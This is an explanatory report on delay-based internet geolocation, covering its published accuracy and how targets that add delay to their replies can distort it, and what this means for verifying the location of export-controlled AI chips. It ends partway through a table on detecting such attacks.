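# Adversarial tests of delay-based internet geolocation and what they imply for locating AI chips

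## How delay measurements bound a machine's position

Delay-based internet geolocation methods estimate a machine's location from how quickly it answers messages. A server at a known place sends the machine a message and times the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a quick reply means the machine cannot be far away, and several servers in different places can narrow its position to a region. Looking up the machine's internet address is a poor substitute. Gueye, Ziviani and colleagues (2004), in *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, noted that an address has no direct relationship to a place, and that the public registries connecting the two can be out of date or hold a single entry for a large block of addresses that one organisation uses in many cities.

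Gueye and colleagues proposed using the method for advertising, regional limits on content and checks on online purchases. Governments have since taken an interest in it because they want to know whether AI chips sold to one country have stayed there. An owner who has moved a chip has a strong reason to make the method give a wrong location, and that changes which of its results a government can rely on.

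In this report, the target is the machine whose position is in question. Landmarks are the servers that time its replies, and the verifier is the party that relies on the result, such as a regulator or a chip maker.

### What a round-trip time contains

The basic measurement is the round-trip time (RTT), the time in milliseconds between a landmark sending a message and receiving the reply. Measuring it requires only the landmark's clock, which is convenient when the verifier does not trust the target. Timing a single direction would require either the target's clock or several synchronized clocks.

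An RTT is the sum of the time the signal spends travelling through cable (propagation), the time it takes to put the message's bits onto the line (transmission), the time each router and the target take to process the message, and the time the message waits in queues at busy routers. Gueye and colleagues divide this total into a fixed delay, which is the same for every message on a given path, and a random delay, made up of queuing and any processing time above the minimum.

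Indirect routes also add delay. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks, which often send it on long detours. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gives the example of a message from Moscow to a server in New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It would travel 11,050 km, compared with a direct distance of about 7,500 km. The extra 3,550 km would add about 18 ms in each direction.

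All of these effects lengthen the RTT, so it cannot be shorter than the time light would take to make the round trip through a fibre laid along the shortest path over the Earth's surface. Gueye and colleagues based their method on this limit.

A landmark sends many messages and keeps the smallest RTT because it sets the tightest upper limit on the target's distance. Suppose four attempts take 9, 7, 31 and 8 ms. The 31 ms message probably waited in a queue. All four readings give true upper limits, so the verifier loses nothing by keeping only the 7 ms one. However, repeating the measurement does not remove the delay from a detour that every message takes, such as one through Munich.

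### From time to distance

Let the target be at distance *d* from the landmark, measured along the Earth's surface. The message has to cover at least *d* on the way out and at least *d* on the way back. If no signal travels faster than some speed *v*, then

RTT ≥ 2*d* / *v*, and therefore *d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2.

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the distance bound, the greatest distance from the landmark at which the target could be. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. Half of that is 100 km, so each millisecond of RTT allows the target to be up to 100 km away. (With the vacuum speed the figure is 150 km, which a verifier might prefer if it fears radio or laser links that outrun fibre.)

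Halving the round-trip time (RTT) gives a valid bound even if the two directions take unequal time. If a message takes 2 ms to go out and 8 ms to come back, the 10 ms RTT gives a bound of 1,000 km, which is looser than the 400 km that the 2 ms leg alone would give. Abdou and van Oorschot (2018), in *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet*, use this by estimating the smaller of the two one-way delays and discarding the larger, on the ground that congestion or a roundabout path must have inflated it.

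No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so an RTT above about 200 ms is compatible with any position on the planet.

### An example with three landmarks

A delay measurement from one landmark places the target inside a disk centred on that landmark. With several landmarks, the target must be inside every disk, so it is in the area where they overlap, called the feasible region. In a flat-map example with three landmarks, A, B and C, the target is 350 km east and 150 km north of A, but the verifier does not know this.

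| Landmark | Position (east, north) | Smallest RTT | Distance bound | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 5.0 ms | 500 km | 381 km |
| B | 800, 0 | 7.0 ms | 700 km | 474 km |
| C | 400, 700 | 6.5 ms | 650 km | 552 km |

Every bound is larger than the true distance, as it must be. The three disks overlap in a three-cornered patch with curved sides and corners at about (250, 433), (497, 57) and (110, 118). The patch covers about 94,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Hungary. The target is somewhere inside it, and the verifier cannot narrow the location further from these three numbers alone.

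Practical methods shrink the region by measuring delays between the landmarks themselves to learn how slow the local network usually is. This calibration makes the estimate more precise, but it also assumes that the path to the target resembles the paths between landmarks.

### Why slow replies prove nothing

If C's smallest RTT were 15 ms instead of 6.5 ms and everything else stayed the same, C's disk would have a radius of 1,500 km and contain the whole overlap of the other two. C's measurement would no longer narrow the feasible region, which would be a lens of about 242,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom.

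A slow reply, like the one to C, does not show whether the target is near or far. The target may be far from C, it may be near C but behind a congested line, or it may have waited before answering. A short RTT proves that the target is near, because no signal could travel a long distance and back in that time.

Real networks produce long RTTs over short distances even when nobody is trying to deceive. IAPS cites average RTTs of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is some nine times further from Seoul. Both are well above the 200 ms ceiling, so neither would exclude any place on Earth.

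The same report gives two examples that use a landmark in Osaka. In the first, a chip in a Tokyo data centre answers with a one-way time (half the RTT) of 4.665 ms, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka, and IAPS concludes that it is implausible for the chip to be in China. In the second, a chip that a buyer has resold to Shanghai answers in 24.24 ms one way, which puts it within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes all of Japan and much of China. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so the bound is more than three times the actual distance, but the verifier cannot tell this from the measurement. The verifier therefore cannot rule out China or conclude that the chip is there.

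*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if the measurements cannot exclude a restricted place because a reply was slow, regulators should treat the chip as though it might be there. This takes away most of the benefit of answering slowly on purpose. However, the verifier will sometimes reject true claims from honest owners with poor connections. This error is called a false rejection, and accepting an untrue claim is called a false acceptance.

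### Three different questions

The word "geolocation" covers three tasks that require quite different evidence. A verifier may want to find where the target is, to check whether it is inside a given region (typically because the owner has claimed so), or only to check whether it is outside a given region, such as a country under export restrictions.

A single fast reply can prove that a target is outside a region. If the nearest point of the restricted region is 600 km from a landmark, an RTT below 6 ms is enough. Extra delay can prevent such a proof but never produce one. In the three-landmark example, suppose the line through A and B is the restricted country's northern border. With the original RTTs, the feasible region stays at least 50 km from that line, so the target is provably outside. With the slow reply from C, half of the lens lies south of the line, and the answer changes from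 "outside" to "unknown".

Showing that a target is inside a region is logically the same as showing that it is outside everywhere else, but the margin can be much smaller. Malaysia begins within about 25 km of any point on Singapore's main island, so a landmark on the island could prove that a chip is in the country only with an RTT of about a quarter of a millisecond or less, which leaves almost no time for equipment and routing delays. The same landmark could show that the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan, more than 1,900 km away, with any RTT up to about 19 ms. Some schemes avoid the difficulty by checking only whether the claimed place lies within the feasible region. This much weaker test can refute a claim but cannot confirm one, and a target can pass it more easily by answering slowly.

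The hardest question to answer is where the target is. Distance bounds give an area, so a method that has to name a single point needs a rule for choosing one, commonly the middle of the feasible region. In the example, the middle is about 75 km from the target when all three replies are quick. When C's reply is slower, the middle moves about 205 km south and the location error (the distance between the true position and the estimate) grows to about 160 km, although the target has not moved and is still inside the region. Extra delay can therefore steer an estimate, even though it cannot falsely prove that the target is near.

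For export controls, it will often be enough to know whether a chip is outside a given region. IAPS treats this narrower task as the one worth implementing on chips soon. It considers it an unsolved problem to locate a chip without prior information about its position when the owner resists.

### Why a verifier wants a chip's country

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers still brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. Smugglers divert many of these chips after they legally leave the exporter for a permitted country, so the verifier needs to know which country a chip is in long after the sale.

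The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chip makers to track where advanced processors are and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use a tool that verifies their chips' identity and location.

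The obvious alternative to a remote check is to send inspectors, but they can be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme put non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in front of inspectors in place of equipment that had already gone to China. A remote check can use a cryptographic signature, which is much harder to counterfeit than a sticker.

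### The signed fresh challenge

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. An attested accelerator can prove its identity and state by signing messages with a private key held in its hardware. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

A landmark can combine this with timing. It generates an unpredictable number, called a fresh challenge, notes the time and sends the challenge to the chip. The chip signs it and returns the result. The landmark notes the arrival time, checks the signature and computes the distance bound from the RTT.

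The signature ties the reply to one chip, and the fresh number ties it to this measurement. If the chip could guess the number, it could send its answer before the question arrived and so appear nearer than it is. If the landmark reused numbers, somebody else could replay a stored answer. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 100 km to the radius, so a slow signing routine makes the bound looser but still valid.

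The check also works only if the chip is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip in a shipping crate or a warehouse cannot answer a challenge, so the check cannot detect diversion in transit until somebody installs the hardware.

### Who is answering?

Every method in this field assumes that the reply comes from the machine the verifier wants to locate. This assumption is fragile without signatures, because landmarks usually identify a target by its internet address, and the machine at that address may be a proxy, a server that passes on traffic for other machines. The delay measurements may then locate the proxy fairly accurately but give no information about the machine behind it.

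Signatures prevent much of this. Suppose a relay in Amsterdam receives a fresh challenge that a chip in Vienna must sign. The relay does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge and wait for the answer. The roughly 935 km between the cities adds at least 9 ms to the RTT over fibre, so the chip cannot appear local to a landmark in Amsterdam.

This still assumes that the private key cannot be copied off the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that if an owner can extract the key and load it onto another device able to run the same protocol, that device can answer from a permitted country while the original chip works elsewhere. The landmarks would then correctly measure the distance to the wrong machine. To address this risk, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by physical characteristics of the hardware instead of stored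 keys. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

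## Constraint-based geolocation and the accuracy claimed for it

The three disks in the earlier example narrowed the location only to an area the size of Hungary. Gueye and colleagues developed constraint-based geolocation, which uses calibration to shrink the disks. They published it in 2004, with a journal version in 2006, and later researchers have compared their own methods with it.

### Fitting the best line

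Each landmark times messages to all the others and plots the results, with distance on the horizontal axis and delay on the vertical axis. Gueye and colleagues fit the line that lies as close as possible to these points without passing above any of them, which they call the best line. Earlier researchers had drawn a line through the middle of the points. Gueye and colleagues argued for using the lower edge instead, because queues, detours and slow equipment can only add delay.

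The line has the form

RTT = *m* × *d* + *b*,

where *d* is the distance in kilometres, *m* is the delay that each kilometre adds, and *b* is a fixed delay that affects every measurement from that landmark, for instance because of a slow connection to the rest of the internet. No point may fall below the line, *b* cannot be negative, and *m* cannot be less than 0.01 ms per kilometre, the figure for light in fibre. Many lines meet these conditions. The method takes the one with the smallest total vertical gap to the points, which is a standard linear-programming problem.

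To use the line on a target, the verifier rearranges it:

*d* = (RTT − *b*) / *m*.

Suppose landmark A from the earlier example has timed four other landmarks. B and C are the same as before, and D and E are new and used only for calibration.

| Other landmark | Distance from A | Smallest RTT |
|---|---|---|
| D | 300 km | 3.8 ms |
| E | 500 km | 8.0 ms |
| B | 800 km | 9.8 ms |
| C | 806 km | 11.0 ms |

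The best line runs through D and B. Its slope is 6.0 ms over 500 km, or 0.012 ms per kilometre, and its intercept is 0.2 ms. E and C lie 1.8 ms and 1.1 ms above it, presumably because their messages take less direct routes. A's RTT to the target was 5.0 ms, so the line gives a distance of (5.0 − 0.2) / 0.012 = 400 km, compared with the distance bound of 500 km and the true distance of 381 km.

### From lines to a location

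Each landmark has its own best line. Suppose the best lines for B and C reduce the radii of their disks from 700 km to 550 km and from 650 km to 600 km, respectively. The three disks now overlap in a patch with corners at about (311, 252), (387, 100) and (262, 116). The patch covers roughly 10,600 square kilometres, a ninth of the earlier area, and still contains the target.

The method estimates the target's location as the centre of this region. Gueye and colleagues join the points where the circles cross and take the centre of the resulting polygon, which is slightly smaller than the region because it leaves out the curved edges. In the example, the centre is about 30 km from the target, compared with about 75 km before calibration.

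This gain risks excluding the target from the region, because a best line only summarises the paths that the landmarks happened to measure. If the path from A to the target were unusually direct, with an RTT of 4.6 ms, the best line would give 367 km, less than the true 381 km. The three disks would still overlap and the region would look normal, but the target would be outside it. The distance bound of 460 km would still hold, because it follows from physics.

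Gueye and colleagues note that if every landmark underestimates the distance to the target, the disks do not overlap and the method returns no location, which they consider better than a wild guess. If only some landmarks underestimate it, the method can return a region in the wrong place. They judged both cases very unlikely, and in their own tests the region always contained the target.

### What the 2004 tests found

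The tests used two sets of machines with known positions. The European set had 42 machines that RIPE, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe, used to measure traffic. Their delays covered ten weeks from December 2002. The American set had 95 machines from a research measurement project, with delays from a single day in January 2003. Each machine in turn was the target, with all the others in its set as landmarks.

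| | Western Europe | Continental United States |
|---|---|---|
| Median location error | 22 km | 95 km |
| Mean location error | 78 km | 182 km |
| Location error that 80% of targets stayed under | 134 km | 277 km |
| Region size that 80% of targets stayed under | about 10,000 km² | about 100,000 km² |
| Share of regions below 1,000 km² | 65% | 25% |

For comparison, "Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts" tested an approach modelled on GeoPing, a 2001 method by Padmanabhan and Subramanian that gives the target the position of the landmark with the most similar pattern of delays. The median error of this approach was about 100 km in Europe and 150 km in the United States.

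Some later papers quote the means, 78 km and 182 km, and others quote the medians, so the same experiment can look two or three times as accurate depending on the paper. Both sets of figures are correct, but they differ because most errors were small and a minority of large ones pulled the means up. Half of the European errors were no more than 22 km, so a mean of 78 km implies that the worse half averaged at least 134 km. By the same arithmetic, the worse half of the American errors averaged at least 269 km. Papers that quote the means also give region sizes of 10,000 and 100,000 square kilometres, which likewise reflect the worse results, since four targets in five had smaller regions.

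Large errors matter more to a verifier than the median error. A regulator that checks thousands of chips will often encounter errors from the worst tenth of cases, and any given chip may be in a location where the error exceeds the median.

The European figures also depend on one-way delays, which RIPE could measure because it ran all 42 machines. A verifier that does not trust its target has to use round-trip times.

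### Why some targets were hard to place

Gueye and colleagues traced the large regions to two main causes. The simpler one is a fixed delay close to the target, such as that of a slow access line. This adds time to every landmark's measurement, so every disk grows. All the machines with a large fixed delay in their own best lines also had large regions when they were targets.

The other cause is that paths from different landmarks can merge before they reach the target. Delays from the other landmarks to a machine in Porto were the same as their delays to Lisbon plus about 5 ms, which indicated that traffic for Porto passed through Lisbon. All the landmarks were therefore making nearly the same measurement, and the method returned a region of about 57,000 square kilometres, or two thirds of Portugal. Traffic for machines in Pullman, Washington, and Bozeman, Montana, similarly passed through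 Seattle, with 10 ms and 15 ms of extra delay. Adding more landmarks on the far side of Lisbon or Seattle would not have helped, because their messages would have used the same last stretch.

The authors warned against extrapolating their results, since both test sets came from well-connected regions where delay follows distance closely.

### Adding routers, and limits on nearness

In 2006 Katz-Bassett and colleagues proposed topology-based geolocation, which estimates the positions of the target and the routers along the path at the same time. Each landmark traces its route to the target and records the RTT to every router on the way. The difference in RTT between neighbouring routers limits how far apart they can be, and routers that appear on several routes link the measurements from different landmarks. Where a router's name includes a city or airport code, the method can use it as a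 hint after checking it against the delays.

Suppose a landmark in Berlin measures a target in Prague, 280 km away, but the message travels through Frankfurt. The route is about 830 km long, so the RTT is at least 8.3 ms and the landmark can only place the target within 830 km of Berlin. If the method has already located the router in Frankfurt, it can subtract the delay of the first leg and place the target within about 410 km of Frankfurt. This reduces the overestimate caused by the detour and gives the verifier a second disk, centred on Frankfurt.

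Katz-Bassett and colleagues reported a median error of 67 km on a set of university machines, against 228 km for the best earlier method. Constraint-based geolocation was among the earlier methods, so its median error on these machines was at least 228 km. Its median error in its developers' own American test was 95 km, so the error more than doubled when the test set changed.

Wong, Stoyanov and Sirer outlined a different improvement in *Geolocalization on the Internet through Constraint Satisfaction* and developed it into a system called *Octant* (2007). Constraint-based geolocation uses only positive constraints, which set a maximum distance to the target. Octant adds negative constraints, which set a minimum distance. It also weights the constraints, so that a single bad measurement does not rule out every location.

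The example shows how a negative constraint works. In A's calibration, the delay was 3.8 ms at 300 km and 8.0 ms at 500 km. If the slowest calibration paths mark the upper limit of normal delay, a reply that takes 5.0 ms must come from at least 357 km away. Excluding the part of the region closer to A than that reduces its area from about 10,600 to about 6,200 square kilometres. The target, 381 km from A, is still inside the region.

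Octant's median error was 35–40 km. However, under a negative constraint, a slow reply counts as evidence of distance, although the target may simply be slow. The constraint is reasonable for an ordinary machine on an ordinary path, but a target that deliberately delays its replies can use it to rule out its own true position. This is one reason later researchers tested these methods with dishonest targets.

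### The street-level claim

In 2011 Wang and colleagues reported a typical error of 690 m. Light in fibre covers 690 m and back in about seven millionths of a second, far less than the normal variation in a router's processing time, so converting delay into distance could not give this accuracy. Their method avoids that conversion at the final stage and relies on a large collection of web servers that businesses, universities and other institutions run on their own premises. These institutions publish their street addresses on their websites.

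*Towards Geolocation of Millions of IP Addresses* (Hu, Heidemann and Pradkin, 2012) describes the method's three stages. The method first finds a broad region, much as constraint-based geolocation does. It then measures delays to known web servers inside that region to narrow it. Finally, it gives the target the position of the web server that appears closest in delay. This last stage depends on relative delay. If two machines are on the same street and share nearly all of their network path, the delay along the shared part cancels out, and the server with the smallest remaining difference is probably the nearest.

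The estimate can therefore be no more accurate than the distance to the nearest suitable web server, which may be a few hundred metres in a university district but many kilometres for an isolated data centre. Hu and colleagues left the method out of their tests because they thought it too difficult to build a detailed enough collection of servers.

### What the favourable figures had in common

The published medians range from 690 m to 228 km, and much of that spread comes from differences in the machines tested. Many of the targets were at universities, which tend to have fast connections, often to a shared academic network, with little of the fixed delay that enlarges a region. In the 2004 tests, the landmarks and targets came from the same measurement projects, so the best lines described the same kind of path that led to the target.

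Landmark density matters just as much. Gueye and colleagues repeated their tests with random subsets of the landmarks and found that the mean error stopped improving at about 30 landmarks in both regions. Katz-Bassett and colleagues found that a method's error is rarely smaller than the distance from the target to the nearest landmark. Hu and colleagues studied this in detail with 400 landmarks on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research machines.

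Shortest Ping estimates a target's position as that of the landmark with the smallest RTT. One experiment applied it to 10,000 random subsets of landmarks of each size and computed the median error over 24 university sites. With five landmarks, the worst draw had a median error above 4,000 km and the best had one below 42 km. The best draw of 50 landmarks achieved about 30 km, and all 400 together about 12 km. Large errors came mainly from draws with no landmark nearby. For a target at New York University, the correlation between the smallest RTT and the location error was 0.88 for Shortest Ping and 0.71 for constraint-based geolocation.

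Hu and colleagues then tested 18 randomly chosen blocks of neighbouring addresses with known positions, each with about 100 machines that answered. The median error with all 400 landmarks rose from 12 km to 105 km, although the method and the landmarks were the same. Using only the ten landmarks nearest to each block also gave 105 km, so the other 390 added almost nothing. For constraint-based geolocation, using only ten nearby landmarks made the median error 11% worse. The 105 km figure may represent only 18 places, because machines in the same block often sit in the same building. Even so, it is a better indication of the error to expect for an unfamiliar target than the result for universities.

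RIPE's public location service, IPmap, has an engine that relies on nearby landmarks. It collects RTTs from measuring devices in the target's own network and keeps the smallest one. If that RTT is above 10 ms, it gives no answer. Otherwise it draws a circle around the device and returns one of the cities inside, favouring large cities and those where many networks interconnect. Du, Candela and colleagues found in *RIPE IPmap Active Geolocation* that 80.3% of its answers were accurate to city level (within 40 km). The median error was 6 km, but one answer in twenty was wrong by more than 344 km. The engine also guesses the city from where internet equipment usually is, so it would place a data centre in open country in the nearest large city, and the measurement would give no sign of the mistake.

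All of these targets also answered promptly, sent their traffic along ordinary routes, and had no reason to mislead the landmarks. The figures are therefore an upper limit on how well the methods can perform, and they do not measure how badly the methods fail against an adversary.

### Replications and accuracy in 2026

In the paper's bibliographic entry, Gueye and colleagues note that students in Nick McKeown's networking class at Stanford repeated the original work in spring 2018 and that the results held up. The replication is a class report, and the judgement that it succeeded comes from Gueye and colleagues.

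Darwich, Rimlinger and colleagues (2023), in *Replication*, could not reproduce the more ambitious claims. Using public measuring equipment on today's internet, they could not get street-level accuracy from the street-level method or locate millions of addresses with the approach that Hu and colleagues had designed for that scale. They argue that the impressive early results are a central reason why nobody has produced an accurate, complete and up-to-date public dataset, and they released their own code and data as a baseline. Their finding leaves open whether a verifier with private landmarks in the right places could do better, but the 690 m figure is not a sound basis for any policy.

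Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, provide the most recent evidence on how constraint-based geolocation performs outside a hand-picked test set. They ran 42 landmarks in 29 countries for 20 days in August 2026. They waited for machines that scan the internet to contact the landmarks, instead of sending messages to targets first, and timed the scanners' responses to the landmarks' replies. This let them measure many machines that ignore unsolicited messages, since 53% of the scanners never answered a direct probe. They then fitted best lines among the landmarks and intersected the disks, as in the 2004 method. The results depended heavily on how many landmarks each scanner had contacted.

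| Landmarks contacted | Scanners with an overlapping region | Median radius of a disk with the same area | Share with a radius of 250 km or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 24,098 | 7,442 km | 2% |
| 10 to 19 | 9,838 | 1,039 km | 21% |
| 20 or more | 4,373 | 427 km | 39% |

A disk with a radius of 7,442 km covers roughly a third of the Earth. These region sizes cannot be compared directly with the location errors above, because the scanners' true locations were unknown and the centre of a large region may happen to be close to the target. They can be compared with the region sizes from 2004. Gueye and colleagues also used 42 machines, all in Western Europe, and 80% of their regions were smaller than a disk with a radius of about 56 km. Spreading the same number of landmarks over six continents made the typical region far larger, even for scanners that had contacted 20 of them. The lower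 density of landmarks is probably not the only reason, since most of the scanners used the networks of ordinary internet providers, whereas the landmarks were rented cloud servers.

The study also contradicts the prediction that disks would almost always overlap. For 11% of the scanners with at least three measurements, no place on Earth satisfied all the limits. The share was 7% with three or four landmarks and 36% with 20 or more. The study attributes the failures mainly to scanners whose paths were faster than any the landmarks had measured among themselves, and to addresses shared by machines in different places. Each added landmark can shrink the region, but it also adds another best line that may be wrong. A verifier that treated best lines as firm limits would reject some true claims, and would do so more often as it added landmarks.

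Ye and colleagues had more success refuting claimed locations, which requires only one landmark and no best line. They used the full speed of light in fibre for this test. Katz-Bassett and colleagues had found that only 0.04% of the paths they measured were faster than four ninths of the speed of light in a vacuum. Using this lower limit would have cut each disk's radius by a third, but might occasionally have refuted a true location. Ye and colleagues also allowed a margin of 50 to 300 km for uncertainty about where their own servers were. Among 113,655 addresses with an RTT of 100 ms or less, they found 6,852, or 6%, that at least one of two commercial location databases had put in a physically impossible place. They conclude that their system is mainly useful for refuting claims and secondarily for locating machines. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (2026) applies the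 same speed-of-light test to four commercial databases, using 2.6 billion measurements of more than five million addresses from the first half of 2026.

Refuting a location claim reliably requires an accurate record of where the landmark is. RIPE Atlas, the largest collection of community-run measuring devices, relies on hosts to report their devices' locations. Izhikevich, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations*, looked for devices that received replies from the internet's root name servers, whose positions are known, faster than the reported distance allows. An updated version of the paper estimates that at least 2% of the devices were not at their reported location at some point between January 2019 and April 2026. The true share may be higher, since the test detects only errors large enough to make a reply seem impossibly fast. If a host moves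 a device 1,000 km without updating its recorded location, the error can make a true claim look impossible or a false claim look possible. Verifiers that use volunteer landmarks would need to check the landmarks' locations first.

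## The 2010 test of targets that add delay

Muir and van Oorschot's *Internet Geolocation and Evasion* (2006) pointed out that earlier researchers had implicitly assumed that nobody was trying to evade location. The survey dealt mainly with targets that hide behind another machine's address. *Dude, where's that IP?*, presented by Gill, Ganjali and colleagues at USENIX Security in August 2010, reported what happens when a target tampers with the delays themselves.

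The researchers were thinking of streaming and gambling sites, and also of cloud customers whose contracts require their virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a provider's hardware) to stay in a particular country. A provider could save money by moving the machines somewhere cheaper. Like the holder of a smuggled chip, the provider owns the hardware and its internet connection, and it decides when to reply.

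### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in the 2010 model owns the target's internet address and wants to convince the verifier that the target is at a forged location. It knows which geolocation method the verifier uses and the address and position of every landmark, so it can treat each landmark's messages differently. It cannot run code on the landmarks, and it can interfere with traffic only on links attached to its own machines. The internet between the two parties is neutral, but its queues and indirect routes add noise that can hide a small deception.

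Gill and colleagues considered a home user who runs a program that delays replies and a cloud provider with a wide network of its own. The provider can also fake routes, but constraint-based geolocation ignores routes, so both attackers have the same power against it.

The model also assumes that the landmarks' messages reach the target itself. Otherwise the attacker could put a proxy at the forged location to answer them. To enforce this for cloud customers, Gill and colleagues suggested a tamper-proof virtual machine containing a secret key that authenticates the measurements, much like the signed fresh challenge. A provider that wanted to cheat would then have to run a copy of the virtual machine at the forged location, which is the expense it was trying to avoid.

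### Why the attacker can lengthen an RTT but not shorten it

To appear at the forged location, the target should give each landmark the RTT that a machine there would have produced. It can do this by waiting before it answers landmarks that are further from the forged location than from its true one, but for landmarks nearer the forged location, it would have to answer sooner than the signal's travel time allows.

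Gill and colleagues name two ways around this. The attacker could find a faster network path to the landmark or slow down the landmark's messages during calibration. The second would work because slow calibration makes a later reply look quick. In the earlier example, landmark A's best line had a fixed delay of 0.2 ms and converted an RTT of 5.0 ms to 400 km. If someone had added 1 ms to all of A's calibration measurements, the fixed delay would be 1.2 ms and the same RTT would give 317 km, less than the true 381 km. Gill and colleagues rule this out because the attacker in their model has no control over the links between landmarks. It also wouldn't work against a verifier that uses plain distance bounds, which need no calibration.

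The target must also be unable to answer a probe before it arrives. A signed fresh challenge ensures this. *Accurate Manipulation of Delay-based Internet Geolocation* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2017) later showed that common measuring tools do not prevent early replies.

The attacker can therefore fake its distance only from the landmarks that should seem further away. It delays its replies to those and answers the others normally. An attacker that knows only where the landmarks are can calculate the delay by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, which gives 0.01 ms for each extra kilometre. Real paths are slower than that, so this attacker adds too little. To seem 238 km further from A, the target in the example waits 2.4 ms, which A's best line converts into only 198 km. An attacker that knows A's best line waits 2.9 ms and gets the full 238 km.

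### Design and results

The test used 50 PlanetLab machines in North America, three of them in Canada. Each machine in turn was the target, with the other 49 as landmarks. Gill and colleagues tried to make each target appear to be at each of 50 forged locations, 40 at universities in the United States and 10 at universities outside North America. They made 2,500 attempts in total. The underlying delays were real, but the attacks ran in a simulator of constraint-based geolocation. An attacker would probably do somewhat worse on a live network, where delays vary from one minute to the next.

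Half of the attempted moves within North America were shorter than 1,379 km. The table gives the results for these moves.

| | Attacker assumes the speed of light in fibre | Attacker knows the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Median forging error | 1,143 km | 671 km |
| Growth in median forging error per km of attempted move | 0.70 km | 0.40 km |
| Apparent move within 45 degrees of the intended direction | 74% | 91% |
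| Canadian targets that appeared in the United States | 65% | 89% |

A target that did nothing would have had a median forging error of about 1,379 km, roughly the distance it wanted to move. An attacker that used the speed of light to calculate its added delays reduced the error only to 1,143 km, while one that knew the calibration reduced it to 671 km. Both attackers controlled the direction of their apparent move better than their apparent location. Gill and colleagues note that 671 km is about half the width of Texas, so an attacker that knows the calibration may be able to appear in a particular state.

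The forging error understates the threat to a verifier that cares only about countries, because the attacker does not need to appear to be in a particular city. The Canadian results are more relevant to such a verifier, but they come from three machines and at most 120 attempts. The attack may not explain all of these results either. If the three machines were near the border, as most large Canadian cities are, the method's ordinary error could have placed some of them in the United States without any added delay.

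Attempts to move a target's apparent location out of North America failed. These moves all exceeded about 5,000 km, and the smallest forging error was 4,947 km, more than the distance from San Francisco to New York.

### Why the estimate falls short

The three-landmark example shows what limits how far added delay can move the estimate. Suppose an adversary controls the target at (350, 150), knows the calibration, and wants the target to appear 250 km further east, at (600, 150).

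| Landmark | True distance | Distance from forged location | Radius before | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 381 km | 618 km | 400 km | 638 km |
| B | 474 km | 250 km | 550 km | 550 km |
| C | 552 km | 585 km | 600 km | 633 km |

The target should seem 224 km closer to B, but it cannot answer B any faster, so B's disk stays the same size. The overlap of the three disks now has corners at about (465, 436), (628, 110) and (256, 84), and its area grows from about 10,600 to about 87,000 square kilometres. The centre of the overlap moves from (320, 156) to (450, 210). This is roughly the right direction, about 30 degrees north of the intended one, but the centre is still 160 km from the forged location.

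The same thing happens with any number of landmarks. Added delay can only enlarge a disk, so the new feasible region contains the old one. If the true position was inside the region before the attack, it stays inside. The region expands toward the forged location without shrinking on the side of the true one, and its centre moves only part of the way. This applies to methods that use only maximum distances, so it does not apply to Octant.

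Geometry explains why at least one disk usually needs to shrink. The line halfway between the true and forged locations separates the points closer to one from the points closer to the other. If the forged location is inside a triangle of landmarks, at least one corner of the triangle must be on the forged location's side of the line, because otherwise the whole triangle would be on the other side. The landmark at that corner is closer to the forged location than to the true one, so its RTT would have to be shorter.

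*Secure Positioning in Wireless Networks* (Čapkun and Hubaux, 2006) uses this fact to verify the positions of radio devices. At least three base stations measure their distance to a device, and a central authority computes the position that best fits the measurements. The authority accepts that position only if it lies inside a triangle of stations and matches each measured distance to within the expected measurement error. If the device delays its answer to one station, that station's measured distance becomes too long to agree with the others. With three stations, the authority can tell that a distance is too long but not always which one.

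Such a strict test is possible because radio signals travel in a straight line at a known speed and the stations measure time to within a few nanoseconds, each of which corresponds to about 30 cm. Internet distance estimates have much larger errors, even when nobody cheats. In the example, A's distance bound was 119 km longer than the true distance. A target can add delay within that slack without producing a contradiction. Gill and colleagues cite this noise as the main difference from the wireless problem.

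The moves out of North America failed for a different reason. Australia, for example, is further than the true position from every landmark in North America, so the target could in principle imitate all the RTTs of a machine there. However, disks set only a maximum distance, so they cannot pin down a place far outside the area that the landmarks surround. In the example, an honest machine 3,000 km east of the middle of the triangle would get an estimate more than 2,500 km from its true position, even if its distance from every landmark were measured exactly. The large forging errors are therefore due to weaknesses in both the method and the attack.

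### Rejecting large regions

The attack always enlarges the feasible region, so a verifier can treat a large region as a warning. Gill and colleagues proposed discarding every result whose region was larger than 1,000,000 square kilometres, about the area of Texas and California combined. They tested this detector on the moves within North America.

| Attack | Share that passed undetected |
|---|---|
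| Attacker assumes the speed of light in fibre, all moves | 36% |
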